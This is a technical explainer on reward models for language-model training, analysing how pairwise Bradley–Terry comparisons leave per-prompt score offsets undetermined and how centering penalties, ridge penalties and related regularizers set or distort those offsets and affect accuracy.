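# Anchoring reward model scores with absolute ratings, centering penalties and reference responses

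## What do pairwise comparisons leave undetermined in a reward model?

A reward model gives a numerical score, r(x,y), to a response y to a prompt x. Developers of language models use these scores where no formula for quality exists, as with summaries or advice. They use them to train a language model toward responses that score well, pick the best of several drafts, or filter a dataset. Most reward models are language models with an added linear layer that outputs a single number.

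The training data usually consist of comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They trained a reward model to predict the log-odds that a summary was the better one, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the summarizing model (the "policy") so that its summaries scored higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the paper was an early application of it to text. Part of the procedure's appeal is that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

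A pairwise comparison shows which of two responses a person prefers, but not how good either one is. A reward model trained on these comparisons gives each response a single score that looks absolute, but not everything the score appears to measure has a basis in the comparisons.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It came from the ranking of players and teams. Applied to responses, it assumes that a rater prefers y1 to y2 with probability

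P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one unit gives 0.731 and a lead of two gives 0.881. Read in the other direction, the gap between two scores is the log-odds of being preferred, that is, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

Training then means finding the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

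L(r) = − average of log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)).

A pair adds 0.313 to the sum if the model scores the preferred response one unit higher than the other, and 1.313 if it scores it one unit lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes fitting a model this way as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss is a pairwise loss, meaning that it depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt.

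### A free constant for every prompt

Take any reward model r and add to all its scores for prompt x a constant c(x), which may differ from prompt to prompt. The gap between two responses to x becomes

[r(x,y1) + c(x)] − [r(x,y2) + c(x)] = r(x,y1) − r(x,y2).

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any preference probability, because the constant cancels when two scores are subtracted. The likelihood of any dataset of same-prompt comparisons therefore stays the same too. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of reward models as filters for training data, gives the full argument. It shows that this constant, the prompt offset, can be any function c of the prompt without affecting the loss or pairwise accuracy (the share of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher). The function c need not be small, smooth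 or related to quality. Same-prompt comparisons therefore leave one offset undetermined for each prompt in the dataset.

Two prompts are enough to see the consequence. Suppose that prompt A has two responses of true quality 3 and 2, and prompt B has two of true quality 1 and 0, all in Bradley–Terry units. Raters prefer the better response to A with probability σ(3 − 2) = 0.731. They prefer the better response to B with probability σ(1 − 0) = 0.731. The worse answer to A beats the better answer to B by a full unit, and no number of comparisons within A and within B will reveal it. Here are three of the infinitely many score functions that fit these preferences perfectly:

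| Score function | A, better | A, worse | B, better | B, worse | Expected loss | Top two of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.582 | both A responses |
| Each prompt's scores sum to zero | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.582 | the better response to each |
| True quality, with B raised by 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.582 | both B responses |

A developer who keeps the top two of the four responses gets an average true quality of 2.5 from the first function, 2 from the second and 0.5 from the third. The loss is the same to the last decimal. (The example supposes that quality is comparable across prompts in the first place. Same-prompt comparisons offer no evidence on that point either.)

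The same model leaves much less undetermined in sport. Fang, Han and colleagues' survey represents comparisons as a graph, with a link between any two items that someone has compared. If a chain of matches connects every player to every other, only one constant for the whole league remains free. In preference data for reward models, people compare responses to a prompt x only with other responses to x, so the graph has at least as many disconnected pieces as there are prompts, and each piece has its own free constant. Collecting more comparisons within the pieces makes the gaps between scores more precise but does not determine these constants. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) observe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the theory does not require comparisons to stay within one prompt, although people usually collect them that way.

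### The unit of reward

In the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to all the scores changes no probability, but doubling them does. For example, doubling a gap of 1 raises the probability that the higher-scored response is preferred from 0.731 to 0.881. The model determines the scale of the scores only because it also assumes how noisy the raters are.

The model follows from assuming that a rater perceives each response's quality as r(x,y) plus random noise from a standard Gumbel distribution, and picks the response with the higher perceived quality. If the noise has scale b instead of 1, the preference probability becomes σ((r(x,y1) − r(x,y2))/b). A score gap of 1 with b = 1 and a gap of 2 with b = 2 both give a probability of 0.731. As Sun and colleagues note, the scores can absorb the noise constant. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026)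 considers a model that also learns the noise, giving each response a mean reward and a standard deviation. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged. In this model, comparisons alone determine neither the zero point nor the unit.

The assumption matters in practice because raters are unlikely to be equally careful on every prompt. If prompt B asked for a long legal analysis and tired raters skimmed it, a true gap of 2 could produce a preference rate of 0.731. One-unit gaps on A and B are therefore equivalent only if the noise is the same on both prompts. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyzes varying attention formally and finds that, without further restrictions, a range of combinations of reward and attention explain the same choices equally well.

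The unit of the reward scale comes from noise in raters' choices, so perfectly consistent raters would reveal even less. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the alternatives, while choices with noise of a known form also reveal the size of the differences. The more often people pick the worse option, the smaller the difference. Ordinary datasets contain little of this information because a typical response appears in only one comparison. A single choice between two responses cannot show a rate such as 0.731, and taken alone it would push the estimated gap toward infinity. The model therefore has to infer rates by pooling similar pairs from many prompts.

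### Identification and convention

Data identify a quantity if enough data would determine it under the stated assumptions. Under the Bradley–Terry model with its fixed noise, comparisons identify the gap between two responses to the same prompt, but not the prompt offset. Uncertainty about the gap shrinks as the dataset grows, whereas no number of comparisons would determine the offset.

Many score functions fit the comparisons equally well, and a convention picks one of them by a rule, not by evidence. The survey of the Bradley–Terry model lists the two customary rules: make the scores sum to zero, or set the score of one chosen item to zero. In the example, applying the first rule to each prompt gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5 for both A and B. The second rule, with the worse response set to zero, gives 1 and 0 for both.

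Direct Preference Optimization (Rafailov et al.), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, contains a less visible convention. It represents the reward r as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the policy before training, and β is a positive constant. A policy's probabilities add up to one, so the average of exp(r/β) under π_ref must equal one for every prompt. If β is 1 and π_ref gives each of a prompt's two responses a probability of one half, the scores are 0.38 and −0.62, again for both A and B.

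All three rules, each with its own set of numbers, score A and B as equal when A is actually two units better. The rules are valid, but the zero difference they produce is not evidence that A and B are equally good. Identifying the true difference requires other data, such as a rating of a single response or a comparison between responses to the two prompts.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines identification more loosely. It counts a preference model as identifiable if unlimited data are enough to infer a reward function that leads to the same behavior as the true one. By that standard, a free prompt offset is not a problem, because it never changes which response to a prompt is best. Whether the standard is appropriate depends on how the scores will be used.

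### When the offset matters

According to Skalse and colleagues, an application tolerates the ambiguity in the data if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in that application.

Ranking the responses to one prompt meets the condition, and so does best-of-n sampling, in which a system draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. So does the standard objective for training a policy, which maximizes expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from π_ref. The best policy under this objective is

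π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator by exp(c(x)/β) and Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy does not change. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma, and it is the reason their method can make do with any one of the equivalent reward functions.

The lemma describes the optimum, not how training reaches it. Offsets that vary widely between prompts add variance to the rewards used in training, so engineers often normalize rewards. Some algorithms remove the offset themselves. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) shows algebraically that a constant added to every reward in the group cancels.

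Any use that compares scores across prompts fails the test. A rule that accepts responses scoring above 1.5 would accept both responses to prompt A and neither response to prompt B if the scores matched the true qualities, all four if B's scores were four units too high, and none if each prompt's scores summed to zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley–Terry score has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning, and advises adding a calibration layer for uses such as safety gating or routing queries between models. This layer helps with a distortion common to all prompts, but if it receives only the score, it cannot undo an offset that differs by prompt, because any increasing function of the score keeps B's misplaced responses above A's.

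A reward model cutoff tuned on one dataset can keep a very different share of responses on another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cutoff for each of six reward models that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset of responses with human ratings. The same cutoffs kept 26 to 35 percent of the other half. On the successor dataset, HelpSteer2, they kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six models. Part of that increase may come from the datasets' different responses and raters rather than from drifting score offsets.

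When several reward models are combined, the offset can change the ranking of responses even within a single prompt. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) considered taking the median or minimum over an ensemble of models to get a cautious score that a policy could not easily exploit. Suppose one model scores the two responses to A as 3 and 2, and another scores them as 2 and 3. The minimum is 2 for both. Adding 10 to the second model's scores leaves its loss unchanged, but the minimums become 3 and 2, which is the first model's ranking. Subtracting 10 instead makes them −8 and −7, which is the second model's ranking. The combined ranking therefore depends on offsets that are accidents of training. Taking the mean avoids this within a prompt because the offsets shift both responses' scores equally. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed the problem by adding a centering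 penalty, which pushes the rewards for each pair toward zero.

### The offset that a network picks anyway

A trained network still outputs definite scores, so its shared parameters must determine some offset for every prompt. Consider a simple reward model of the form w·f(x,y) + v·g(x), where f lists features of the response in its context, such as factual accuracy, and g lists features of the prompt alone, such as its topic. Comparisons train w. If accurate responses win within prompts, they will score higher on every prompt, and a prompt with mostly accurate responses will rightly have higher scores. The term v·g(x) cancels in every comparison, so the gradient of the pairwise loss with respect to v is zero and v stays at its initial value. Real networks do not separate the two parts so neatly, and their offsets mix sensible generalization with arbitrary components that the loss never corrects.

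In practice, a reward model's average score for a prompt can be partly predicted from the prompt alone. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer each of 4,000 prompts 32 times and averaged the scores from Bradley–Terry reward models. The prompts covered coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. In theory these averages contain an arbitrary constant per prompt and need not be predictable, but for one of the reward models, a linear model given only a numerical representation of the prompt explained 46 to 59 percent of the variance on unseen prompts, and 19 to 50 percent within single categories. The researchers speculate that training on many prompts with few responses each may push a network toward one common scale. Predictable scores can still be wrong, since a reward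 model that gave every cooking question two extra points would be very easy to predict.

Human ratings provide a partial check on whether differences in average score between prompts are meaningful. On HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that differences between prompts account for 34 to 64 percent of the variance in their six models' scores, while human ratings of the same responses show almost no such differences. On the original HelpSteer, where ratings do differ by prompt, the models' average score for a prompt correlates with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. The score differences there partly track human ratings but also include much that the ratings don't explain. Three of the six models were trained on ratings rather than comparisons, so these figures describe reward models in general more than the effect of the pairwise loss.

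When the six models selected the top 30 percent of responses in the HelpSteer pool, they fell short of the best possible selection mostly because they took too many responses from some prompts and too few from others. This accounted for a loss of 0.36 to 0.48 points on the 0-to-4 helpfulness scale, while errors in ranking responses to the same prompt accounted for 0.04 to 0.06 points. The true losses are probably smaller, because only one annotator rated each response and the best possible selection benefits from chance errors in those ratings. Benchmarks such as RewardBench can detect only the ranking errors, because they compare responses to the same prompt.

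## What does a penalty that centers rewards on zero fix?

The easiest way to set the prompt offset is to add a term to the training loss that grows as scores move away from zero. This takes no new labels, so it adds no evidence about which prompts have the better responses, and any zero it sets is a convention. Some of the penalties in use set a separate zero for every prompt, while another sets little more than one zero for the whole dataset. Several also compress the real differences between responses.

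### The pair-sum penalty

The usual centering penalty comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who wanted medians and minimums over an ensemble of reward models to make sense. For each training pair it adds to the loss

η(r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻))²,

where η is a small positive weight. They used η = 0.01 for both of their tasks with pairwise data. In a third task, judging whether a summary is faithful to its source, they trained on labels for single responses and needed no penalty, because such labels leave no offset free.

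Their printed equation has the wrong sign. It adds the penalty to a log-likelihood that training maximizes, so a model could increase the total without limit by moving every score away from zero. The surrounding text describes regularizing the sum toward zero, so they must have meant to subtract the penalty. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) subtracts the penalty from a maximized likelihood, with a weight of 0.001.

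Software libraries avoid the problem by adding the penalty to a loss that they minimize. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, calls the penalty's weight `center_rewards_coefficient`. The penalty is off by default, and the library's *Reward Modeling* documentation recommends a weight of 0.01. EasyDeL, another training library, adds the average squared pair sum to a loss that it minimizes too. Some specialized reward models also use the penalty, including *ToolRM* (2025), which scores a language model's calls to external tools. *BaseReward* (2025), a reward model for images and text, tested weights from 0 to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its default training.

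### One pair per prompt

Suppose first that each prompt has one pair of responses and that training can set every score freely. Write the two scores as m + d/2 and m − d/2, where m is their average and d is the gap between them. If the first response won, the loss for the pair is

log(1 + e^(−d)) + 4ηm².

The first term depends only on the gap and the second only on the average, so for any positive η the penalty brings the average to exactly zero without changing the gap. A larger η makes the average reach zero sooner in training.

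In the running example, both gaps are 1, so both prompts get scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The true qualities (3 and 2 for A, 1 and 0 for B) fit the comparisons equally well, but their pair sums are 5 and 1. At η = 0.01, these sums add penalties of 0.25 and 0.01, which raise the average loss from 0.582 to 0.712. Training with the penalty therefore favors scores that make A and B look equally good over the correct ones.

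A score under this convention measures how far a response lies above the midpoint of its own training pair, so the same response can get a different score if the dataset pairs it with something else. A's better response scores 0.5 when paired with a response of quality 2, but it would score 1.5 if paired with one of quality 0.

For an ensemble, this is good enough. If two models rank A's responses in opposite orders, each with a gap of 1, the penalty gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5 in one model and −0.5 and 0.5 in the other. The minimum is then −0.5 for both responses, whatever the accidents of training. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their mean. Without a shared zero, that rule would treat accidental differences in offset as disagreement about quality. The members only need to use the same zero for a prompt, and it doesn't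 matter whether that zero is comparable with another prompt's. (The guarantee covers the training pairs. On new responses, the members' offsets can drift apart again.)

Centered scores can also look more informative than they are. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies the penalty to a reward model for mathematical reasoning and cites well-separated score distributions as evidence that it separates good responses from bad ones more clearly. Some of that separation would appear even if the model had learned nothing more. In the running example, the preferred responses have true qualities of 3 and 1 and the rejected ones 2 and 0, so the two groups overlap. Centering removes the difference between the prompts, so every preferred response scores 0.5, every rejected one scores −0.5, and the groups no longer overlap.

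Centering rewards on zero gives a developer a sensible cutoff for accepting solutions if every training pair consists of one correct and one incorrect solution, because the midpoint of each pair then falls between correct and incorrect. But the cutoff works because of how the developer built the pairs. If both solutions in a pair were correct and one was more elegant, the penalty would still put zero midway between them.

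Scores used only within a prompt don't need a centering penalty. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a language model that writes software compares its own attempts at a task, and a regularized Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into scores. The paper describes these scores as relative preferences among attempts at the same task that had the same outcome, not as a quality scale shared across tasks. The method then standardizes the scores within each group and gives no comparison-based reward to an attempt that is alone in its group.

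### Several responses per prompt

The penalty no longer leaves gaps alone once a prompt has more than two responses. Suppose that raters compare n responses in all n(n−1)/2 pairs. Write each score as r_i = m + d_i, where m is the prompt's average score and the deviations d_i sum to zero. The squared sum for one pair is

(r_i + r_j)² = 4m² + 4m(d_i + d_j) + (d_i + d_j)².

Adding up over all pairs, the first term gives 2n(n−1)m². The middle term vanishes, because each deviation appears n−1 times and the deviations sum to zero. The last term gives (n−1)Σd_i² plus twice the sum of all products d_i·d_j, and those doubled products add up to −Σd_i², again because the deviations sum to zero. The total is

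2n(n−1)m² + (n−2)Σd_i².

For n = 2, the second part is zero, which matches the result for a single pair. For larger n, the penalty also grows with the differences that the comparisons measured between responses.

If prompt A has a third response of true quality 1 and raters compare all three pairs equally often, the correct centered scores are 1, 0 and −1. At η = 0.01, the loss is lowest at about 0.95, 0 and −0.95. At η = 0.1, the largest weight that *BaseReward* tried, the outer scores shrink to about 0.70 and −0.70. The responses stay in the same order, but a unit of reward no longer equals one unit of log-odds. The compression does not grow indefinitely with n, because the penalty averaged over pairs approaches 4m² plus twice the variance of the scores.

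These results assume that raters compare every pair. Many datasets instead compare one favored response with several alternatives. Suppose an answer of quality 3 beats three drafts of quality 2, and nobody compares the drafts with each other. Scores of 0.5 for the answer and −0.5 for each draft keep every gap correct and make each compared pair sum to zero, but the four scores average −0.25. The penalty centers compared pairs, which is the same as centering all the scores for a prompt only in a balanced design.

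### When prompts share a network

A real reward model cannot set each score freely, since all its scores come from the same parameters. This changes what the penalty does, even with one pair per prompt. Imagine a very simple network that has already learned to recognize quality q and computes

r = w·q + b,

with a single weight w and a single constant b for all prompts. It cannot shift A without shifting B. Trained on the comparisons alone, it learns w = 1 and ranks all four responses correctly.

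The penalty applies to the pair sums, which are 5w + 2b for A and w + 2b for B. It is smallest at b = −1.5w, which leaves sums of 2w and −2w and an average penalty of 4ηw². The network can lower that only by reducing w. At η = 0.01, the total loss is lowest at w = 0.72, and the four scores become 1.08, 0.36, −0.36 and −1.08. A's responses still score above B's, so the penalty has not equalized the prompts for this network. It has also shrunk the gap within each prompt, the only quantity that the comparisons identify, from 1 to 0.72.

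A network with a feature for the prompt's topic can instead subtract 2.5 from every score on A's topic and 0.5 from every score on B's, keep w at 1 and incur no penalty. The responses to each prompt then score 0.5 and −0.5. The pairwise loss does not train this feature, so only the penalty does, and it trains the feature to cancel whatever average quality the topic predicts. This removes arbitrary offsets, but also any correct generalization about which prompts have good responses.

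Large language models can recognize a topic, but how much of its average they cancel also depends on the penalty's weight and the length of training, which is often short. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, for example, trains for two passes over the data at a weight of 0.001. A trained model probably ends up between the two simple networks, with its prompt averages pulled partway toward zero.

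### Centering a whole batch

Hugging Face's documentation introduces the pair-sum penalty as a way to get rewards that average zero. Developers often do this by subtracting a model's average score from each reward, but the two methods are not equivalent. Subtracting the overall average of 1.5 from the true qualities gives 1.5 and 0.5 for A and −0.5 and −1.5 for B, so A's responses still score two units higher than B's. The pair-sum penalty sets the average to zero separately for each pair, which removes this difference when scores are free.

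Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) proposed a penalty closer to plain subtraction in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They studied reward models that keep improving on familiar data while getting worse on unfamiliar prompts and responses. They traced the problem to the internal vector from which a reward model computes its score, whose length varies too much from one response to another. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds the penalty λ·r̄², where r̄ is the average of all 2B scores in a training batch of B pairs.

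As printed, the penalty constrains only the average score of each batch. Its gradient with respect to every score is λr̄/B, so a step against it shifts all the scores equally. If a batch has scores of 50 and −50, the average is zero and the penalty has no effect on either score.

The paper prints a different gradient, proportional to each response's own score. That gradient would be correct for a penalty on the average of the squares, not on the square of the average. Such a penalty would pull the scores of 50 and −50 both strongly toward zero. The paper's stated aim of restraining extreme rewards fits the average of squares better, while the method's name and loss formula fit the squared average. It is unclear from the equations alone which of the two produced the paper's results.

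The table shows the difference on the running example. It gives the size of each penalty, before weighting, for the three score functions from the previous section with each one's overall average subtracted.

| Score function | Scores for A | Scores for B | Average squared pair sum | Squared batch average | Average of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 | 4 | 0 | 1.25 |
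| Each prompt's scores sum to zero | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| True quality, with B raised by 4 | −0.5, −1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 1.25 |

When both prompts are in one batch, the squared batch average does not restrict the difference between A and B. The other two penalties are lowest when there is no difference. None of the three is lower for the true scores than for the scores that reverse the order of the prompts.

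Training reshuffles its batches, and this gives the squared average a slight grip on individual prompts. Let μ be the average score over the whole dataset and s² the variance of the pair averages. For randomly drawn batches, the expected penalty is

λ(μ² + s²/B).

The second term favors equal averages for all prompts, but its weight falls as batches grow. With one pair per batch, the formula is the pair-sum penalty divided by four. Hong and colleagues used batches of 128 and, in their main experiments, λ = 0.001, which gives differences between pair averages a weight of about 0.000008. The pair-sum penalty at η = 0.01 gives them a weight of 0.04, roughly 5,000 times as much. As printed, the batch penalty therefore sets the overall zero but leaves the prompt offsets almost unchanged.

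Even the overall average is zero only on the training data. When Hong and colleagues used their reward models to train a policy, rewards ranged from roughly −0.75 to 1 under the penalized model and from roughly 1 to 3 under the ordinary one. The penalty shifted the scale, but rewards soon rise above zero as a policy learns to score well.

### Penalties on each score

The average of squares is a form of the ridge penalty, which statisticians have long used to keep estimates from growing too large. It adds λΣr_i² to the loss, summing over responses. With the same notation as before, the sum for one prompt is

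Σr_i² = nm² + Σd_i².

A ridge penalty sets each prompt's average score to zero and shrinks the differences between scores, even when there are only two responses. The pair-sum penalty over all pairs of n responses equals (n−2)Σr_i² + (Σr_i)², which is a ridge penalty plus the squared total. The ridge part drops out when n is 2. On the running example with λ = 0.01, the ridge penalty gives the two responses to each prompt scores of about 0.48 and −0.48.

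A ridge penalty shrinks the gaps between scores, which also keeps them finite when one side wins every comparison. Centering does not. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player who beats another five times out of five. The scores that best fit this record are infinitely far apart, as they are for a pair of responses with a single recorded preference. The pair-sum penalty doesn't limit this gap, because scores of plus and minus one million also sum to zero. With a ridge penalty at λ = 0.01, the gap is about 3.4 after one win and 4.7 after five.

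Glickman proposes two substitutes for the ridge penalty that are easier to interpret, both of which work by adding imaginary results to the data. One introduces a "phantom player" whose strength is fixed at zero. Every real competitor gets one win and one loss against it, each counted with weight ρ. For a competitor with score r, this adds to the loss

ρ[2 log(1 + e^r) − r] ≈ ρ(2 log 2 + r²/4),

where the approximation holds near zero. Moderate scores thus feel a ridge penalty with λ = ρ/4. Far from zero, the phantom penalty grows in proportion to the score instead of its square. With ρ = 1, a score of 1 costs 0.24 more than a score of 0, compared with 0.25 for the matching ridge penalty, while a score of 10 costs 8.6 more, compared with 25. A few extreme responses therefore have less influence on the fit.

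For a reward model, the phantom would be an imaginary response that is equally good on every prompt. Real comparisons with it would be informative, because A's better response, at quality 3, would beat an opponent of quality 0 about 95 percent of the time, while B's worse response would beat it half the time. The phantom's results don't reflect this difference, since each response gets one win and one loss however good it is, so A and B again have the same average.

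Glickman's other proposal adds δ wins and δ losses between every pair of real competitors. These "pseudo-games" limit the gaps between scores. After a single win and no other evidence, the estimated probability of winning again is (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ), so a developer who thinks 0.99 is reasonable should choose δ = 1/98. Pseudo-games depend only on score differences, so they don't fix the overall zero. In a reward model, pseudo-games within each prompt don't affect the prompt offset either. Adding them between prompts A and B connects the two, but it records an even result for every response to A against every response to B, which pulls the two averages together.

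Label smoothing resembles adding pseudo-games within prompts, because it counts each recorded preference as mostly a win and slightly a loss. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* uses shares of 0.95 and 0.05, which limit the best-fitting reward gap for a response that always wins to log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Smoothing cannot change the prompt offset, so the paper's centering penalty is not redundant.

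A developer can also penalize the range of the scores. For example, adding

−κ[log(5 − r) + log(5 + r)]

for each response, with a small positive weight κ, confines all scores to the interval between −5 and 5, because the penalty becomes infinite at either end. Near zero it behaves like a ridge penalty with λ = κ/25. For a given gap, it is lowest when the two scores lie symmetrically around zero, so with one pair per prompt it centers each pair as well. The fixed limits may be convenient for whatever system uses the scores, but a score of 4 on one prompt still need not mean the same as a score of 4 on another.

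All these penalties need a weight, and Glickman suggests choosing it by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the data with several weights and keeping the one that best predicts the remaining comparisons. This is a good test for a baseball league, where teams meet often enough to form one connected network. Glickman finds that all three penalties, once tuned, give very similar team strengths for the 2025 Major League season. For a reward model, cross-validation can show whether the gaps have shrunk too much or too little, but not whether the prompts should have a common average, because the held-out comparisons are also between responses to the same prompt.

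That common average is better understood as an assumption, because a ridge penalty is mathematically equivalent to assuming, before seeing any comparisons, that every score comes from a normal distribution centered on zero. For a reward model, this means expecting no prompt's responses to be better than another's. The assumption is nearly true for HelpSteer2, where average human ratings hardly differ between prompts, but less so for the original HelpSteer. In the running example, it is wrong by two units.

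## Does centering change how accurate a reward model is?

Prompt offsets don't affect pairwise accuracy, so centering a finished reward model cannot change its accuracy. A centering penalty during training can change it as a side effect, because the parameters that determine the offsets also determine the gaps between scores. In published experiments with these penalties, accuracy has fallen, risen or stayed the same.

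### How a penalty can reorder responses

The simple network in the previous section, which computes r = w·q + b from quality q, still ranks every pair correctly under the penalty, because shrinking all score gaps by the same factor doesn't change the order of the responses. The order can change if a network uses two features and the penalty shrinks the weight on one more than the weight on the other.

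Suppose the responses to A and B also differ in polish, p, which is 0.5 for one response in each pair and −0.5 for the other. The more polished response has higher quality in half of the pairs. Raters' log-odds of preferring a response equal its lead in quality plus half its lead in polish. The higher-quality response then wins with probability σ(1.5) = 0.818 if it is more polished and σ(0.5) = 0.622 if it is less polished. A network that computes r = w·q + v·p + b learns w = 1 and v = 0.5 from the comparisons alone. It ranks the higher-quality response first in every pair and agrees with raters 72 percent of the time, which is the most any model can achieve here.

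Polish averages zero in every pair, so the pair-sum penalty doesn't directly affect v. Quality averages 2.5 on A and 0.5 on B, so the penalty reduces w. At η = 0.01, the network learns w = 0.71 and v = 0.45, and the rankings stay the same. At η = 0.1, it learns w = 0.21 and v = 0.40. Polish now outweighs quality, so the network ranks the polished response higher in every pair, and agreement with raters falls to 60 percent.

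The same mechanism can also improve accuracy. Response length varies a lot between prompts, and a reward model that has learned to overvalue length would benefit from a penalty that reduces the weight it gives to length. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward models fitted to individual users, derives the general rule for scores that are linear in their features. The penalty discourages reliance on features that the two responses in a pair share, to the extent that those features vary from pair to pair. This improves accuracy if the shared features predict people's preferences poorly, and reduces it if they predict them well.

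### Accuracy at larger weights

*BaseReward* reports the clearest negative result. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model for images and text, was trained on about 200,000 preference pairs, accuracy generally fell as the weight of the pair-sum penalty rose from 0 to 0.1, so the final model omits the penalty. The paper plots the decline but mentions no repeated runs and does not investigate the cause. A small dip at any one weight could be noise, but the downward trend appears on several measures.

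Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of weights and repeated each run with five random seeds. They froze the language model and trained only a small scoring layer on its output, using ratings from HelpSteer2 and human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Their penalty squares the average of a pair instead of the sum, so their weight of 0.01 corresponds to η = 0.0025. At that weight, accuracy on unseen pairs changed by −0.02 ± 0.14 percentage points on HelpSteer2 and by 0.00 ± 0.36 on Reddit. The pairwise loss improved by 0.006 and 0.002 at that weight, but worsened by 0.066 and 0.078 at a weight of 1 (η = 0.25). Because the language model was frozen, the penalty could not change its features, so these results may understate the penalty's effect in ordinary training.

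Software libraries suggest different weights within this range. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* suggests 0.01 but gives no accuracy figures, and refers readers to pull request 1932, which added the penalty, for reference results. EasyDeL's *reward config* defaults to 0.1, the largest weight in the *BaseReward* test.

### Gains from a batch penalty

Hong and colleagues reported better accuracy with their batch-wise penalty, which pushes the average score of each batch toward zero. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "gold" judge in place of people, so that the standard of quality was known. They took 51,200 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from 17 language models, and used ArmoRM to pick the better of two responses to each. They then trained reward models of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families on these pairs, with four random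 seeds each.

The four test sets differed in whether the prompts and the language models that wrote the responses were new. The first used the two remaining UltraFeedback responses to each training prompt. The second used new prompts, the third used responses from four new language models, and the fourth used both. On the last three sets, each prompt had four responses, and the measure was Kendall's τ, which is the share of response pairs that the reward model orders as ArmoRM does, minus the share that it orders the other way. A τ of 0.6 means agreement on 80 percent of pairs. All four tests compare responses to the same prompt, so none can detect a prompt offset.

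Hong and colleagues tested three alternatives to the plain Bradley–Terry loss. A hinge loss stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores once it reaches a fixed margin. A normalized loss divides the gap by √(r(x,y⁺)² + r(x,y⁻)²), so scaling up both scores does not reduce the loss. BT-DR adds two logistic terms to the plain loss, one that pushes the preferred response's score up and one that pushes the rejected response's score down. The table gives averages over the four reward models for which the paper prints full results.

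| Training loss | Training prompts, familiar response models (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New response models (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.838 | 0.671 | 0.571 | 0.565 |
| Hinge | 0.836 | 0.667 | 0.569 | 0.562 |
| Normalized | 0.810 | 0.622 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| BT-DR | 0.829 | 0.653 | 0.541 | 0.539 |
| Batch-wise penalty | 0.840 | 0.682 | 0.581 | 0.580 |

The batch-wise penalty has the best average on every test, but the gains are small. When both the prompts and the response models are new, τ rises by 0.015, so the reward model orders about 0.8 percent more of the pairs correctly. On that test, the gain is 0.024 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.001 for the 1.5-billion one. By comparison, τ falls by about 0.1 under the plain loss when the response models are new instead of familiar.

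The alternatives also provide some evidence that a fixed zero is not what helps. If a pair's scores are again written as m + d/2 and m − d/2, the normalized loss depends on d/√(2m² + d²/2), which for any positive gap d is largest when m is zero. For a given gap, the extra terms in BT-DR are also smallest when m is zero. Both losses therefore push each pair's mean score toward zero, and both did worse than the plain loss on every test with every model. The batch-wise penalty did best, although as printed it barely constrains the scores for individual prompts.

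### A trade between easy and hard comparisons

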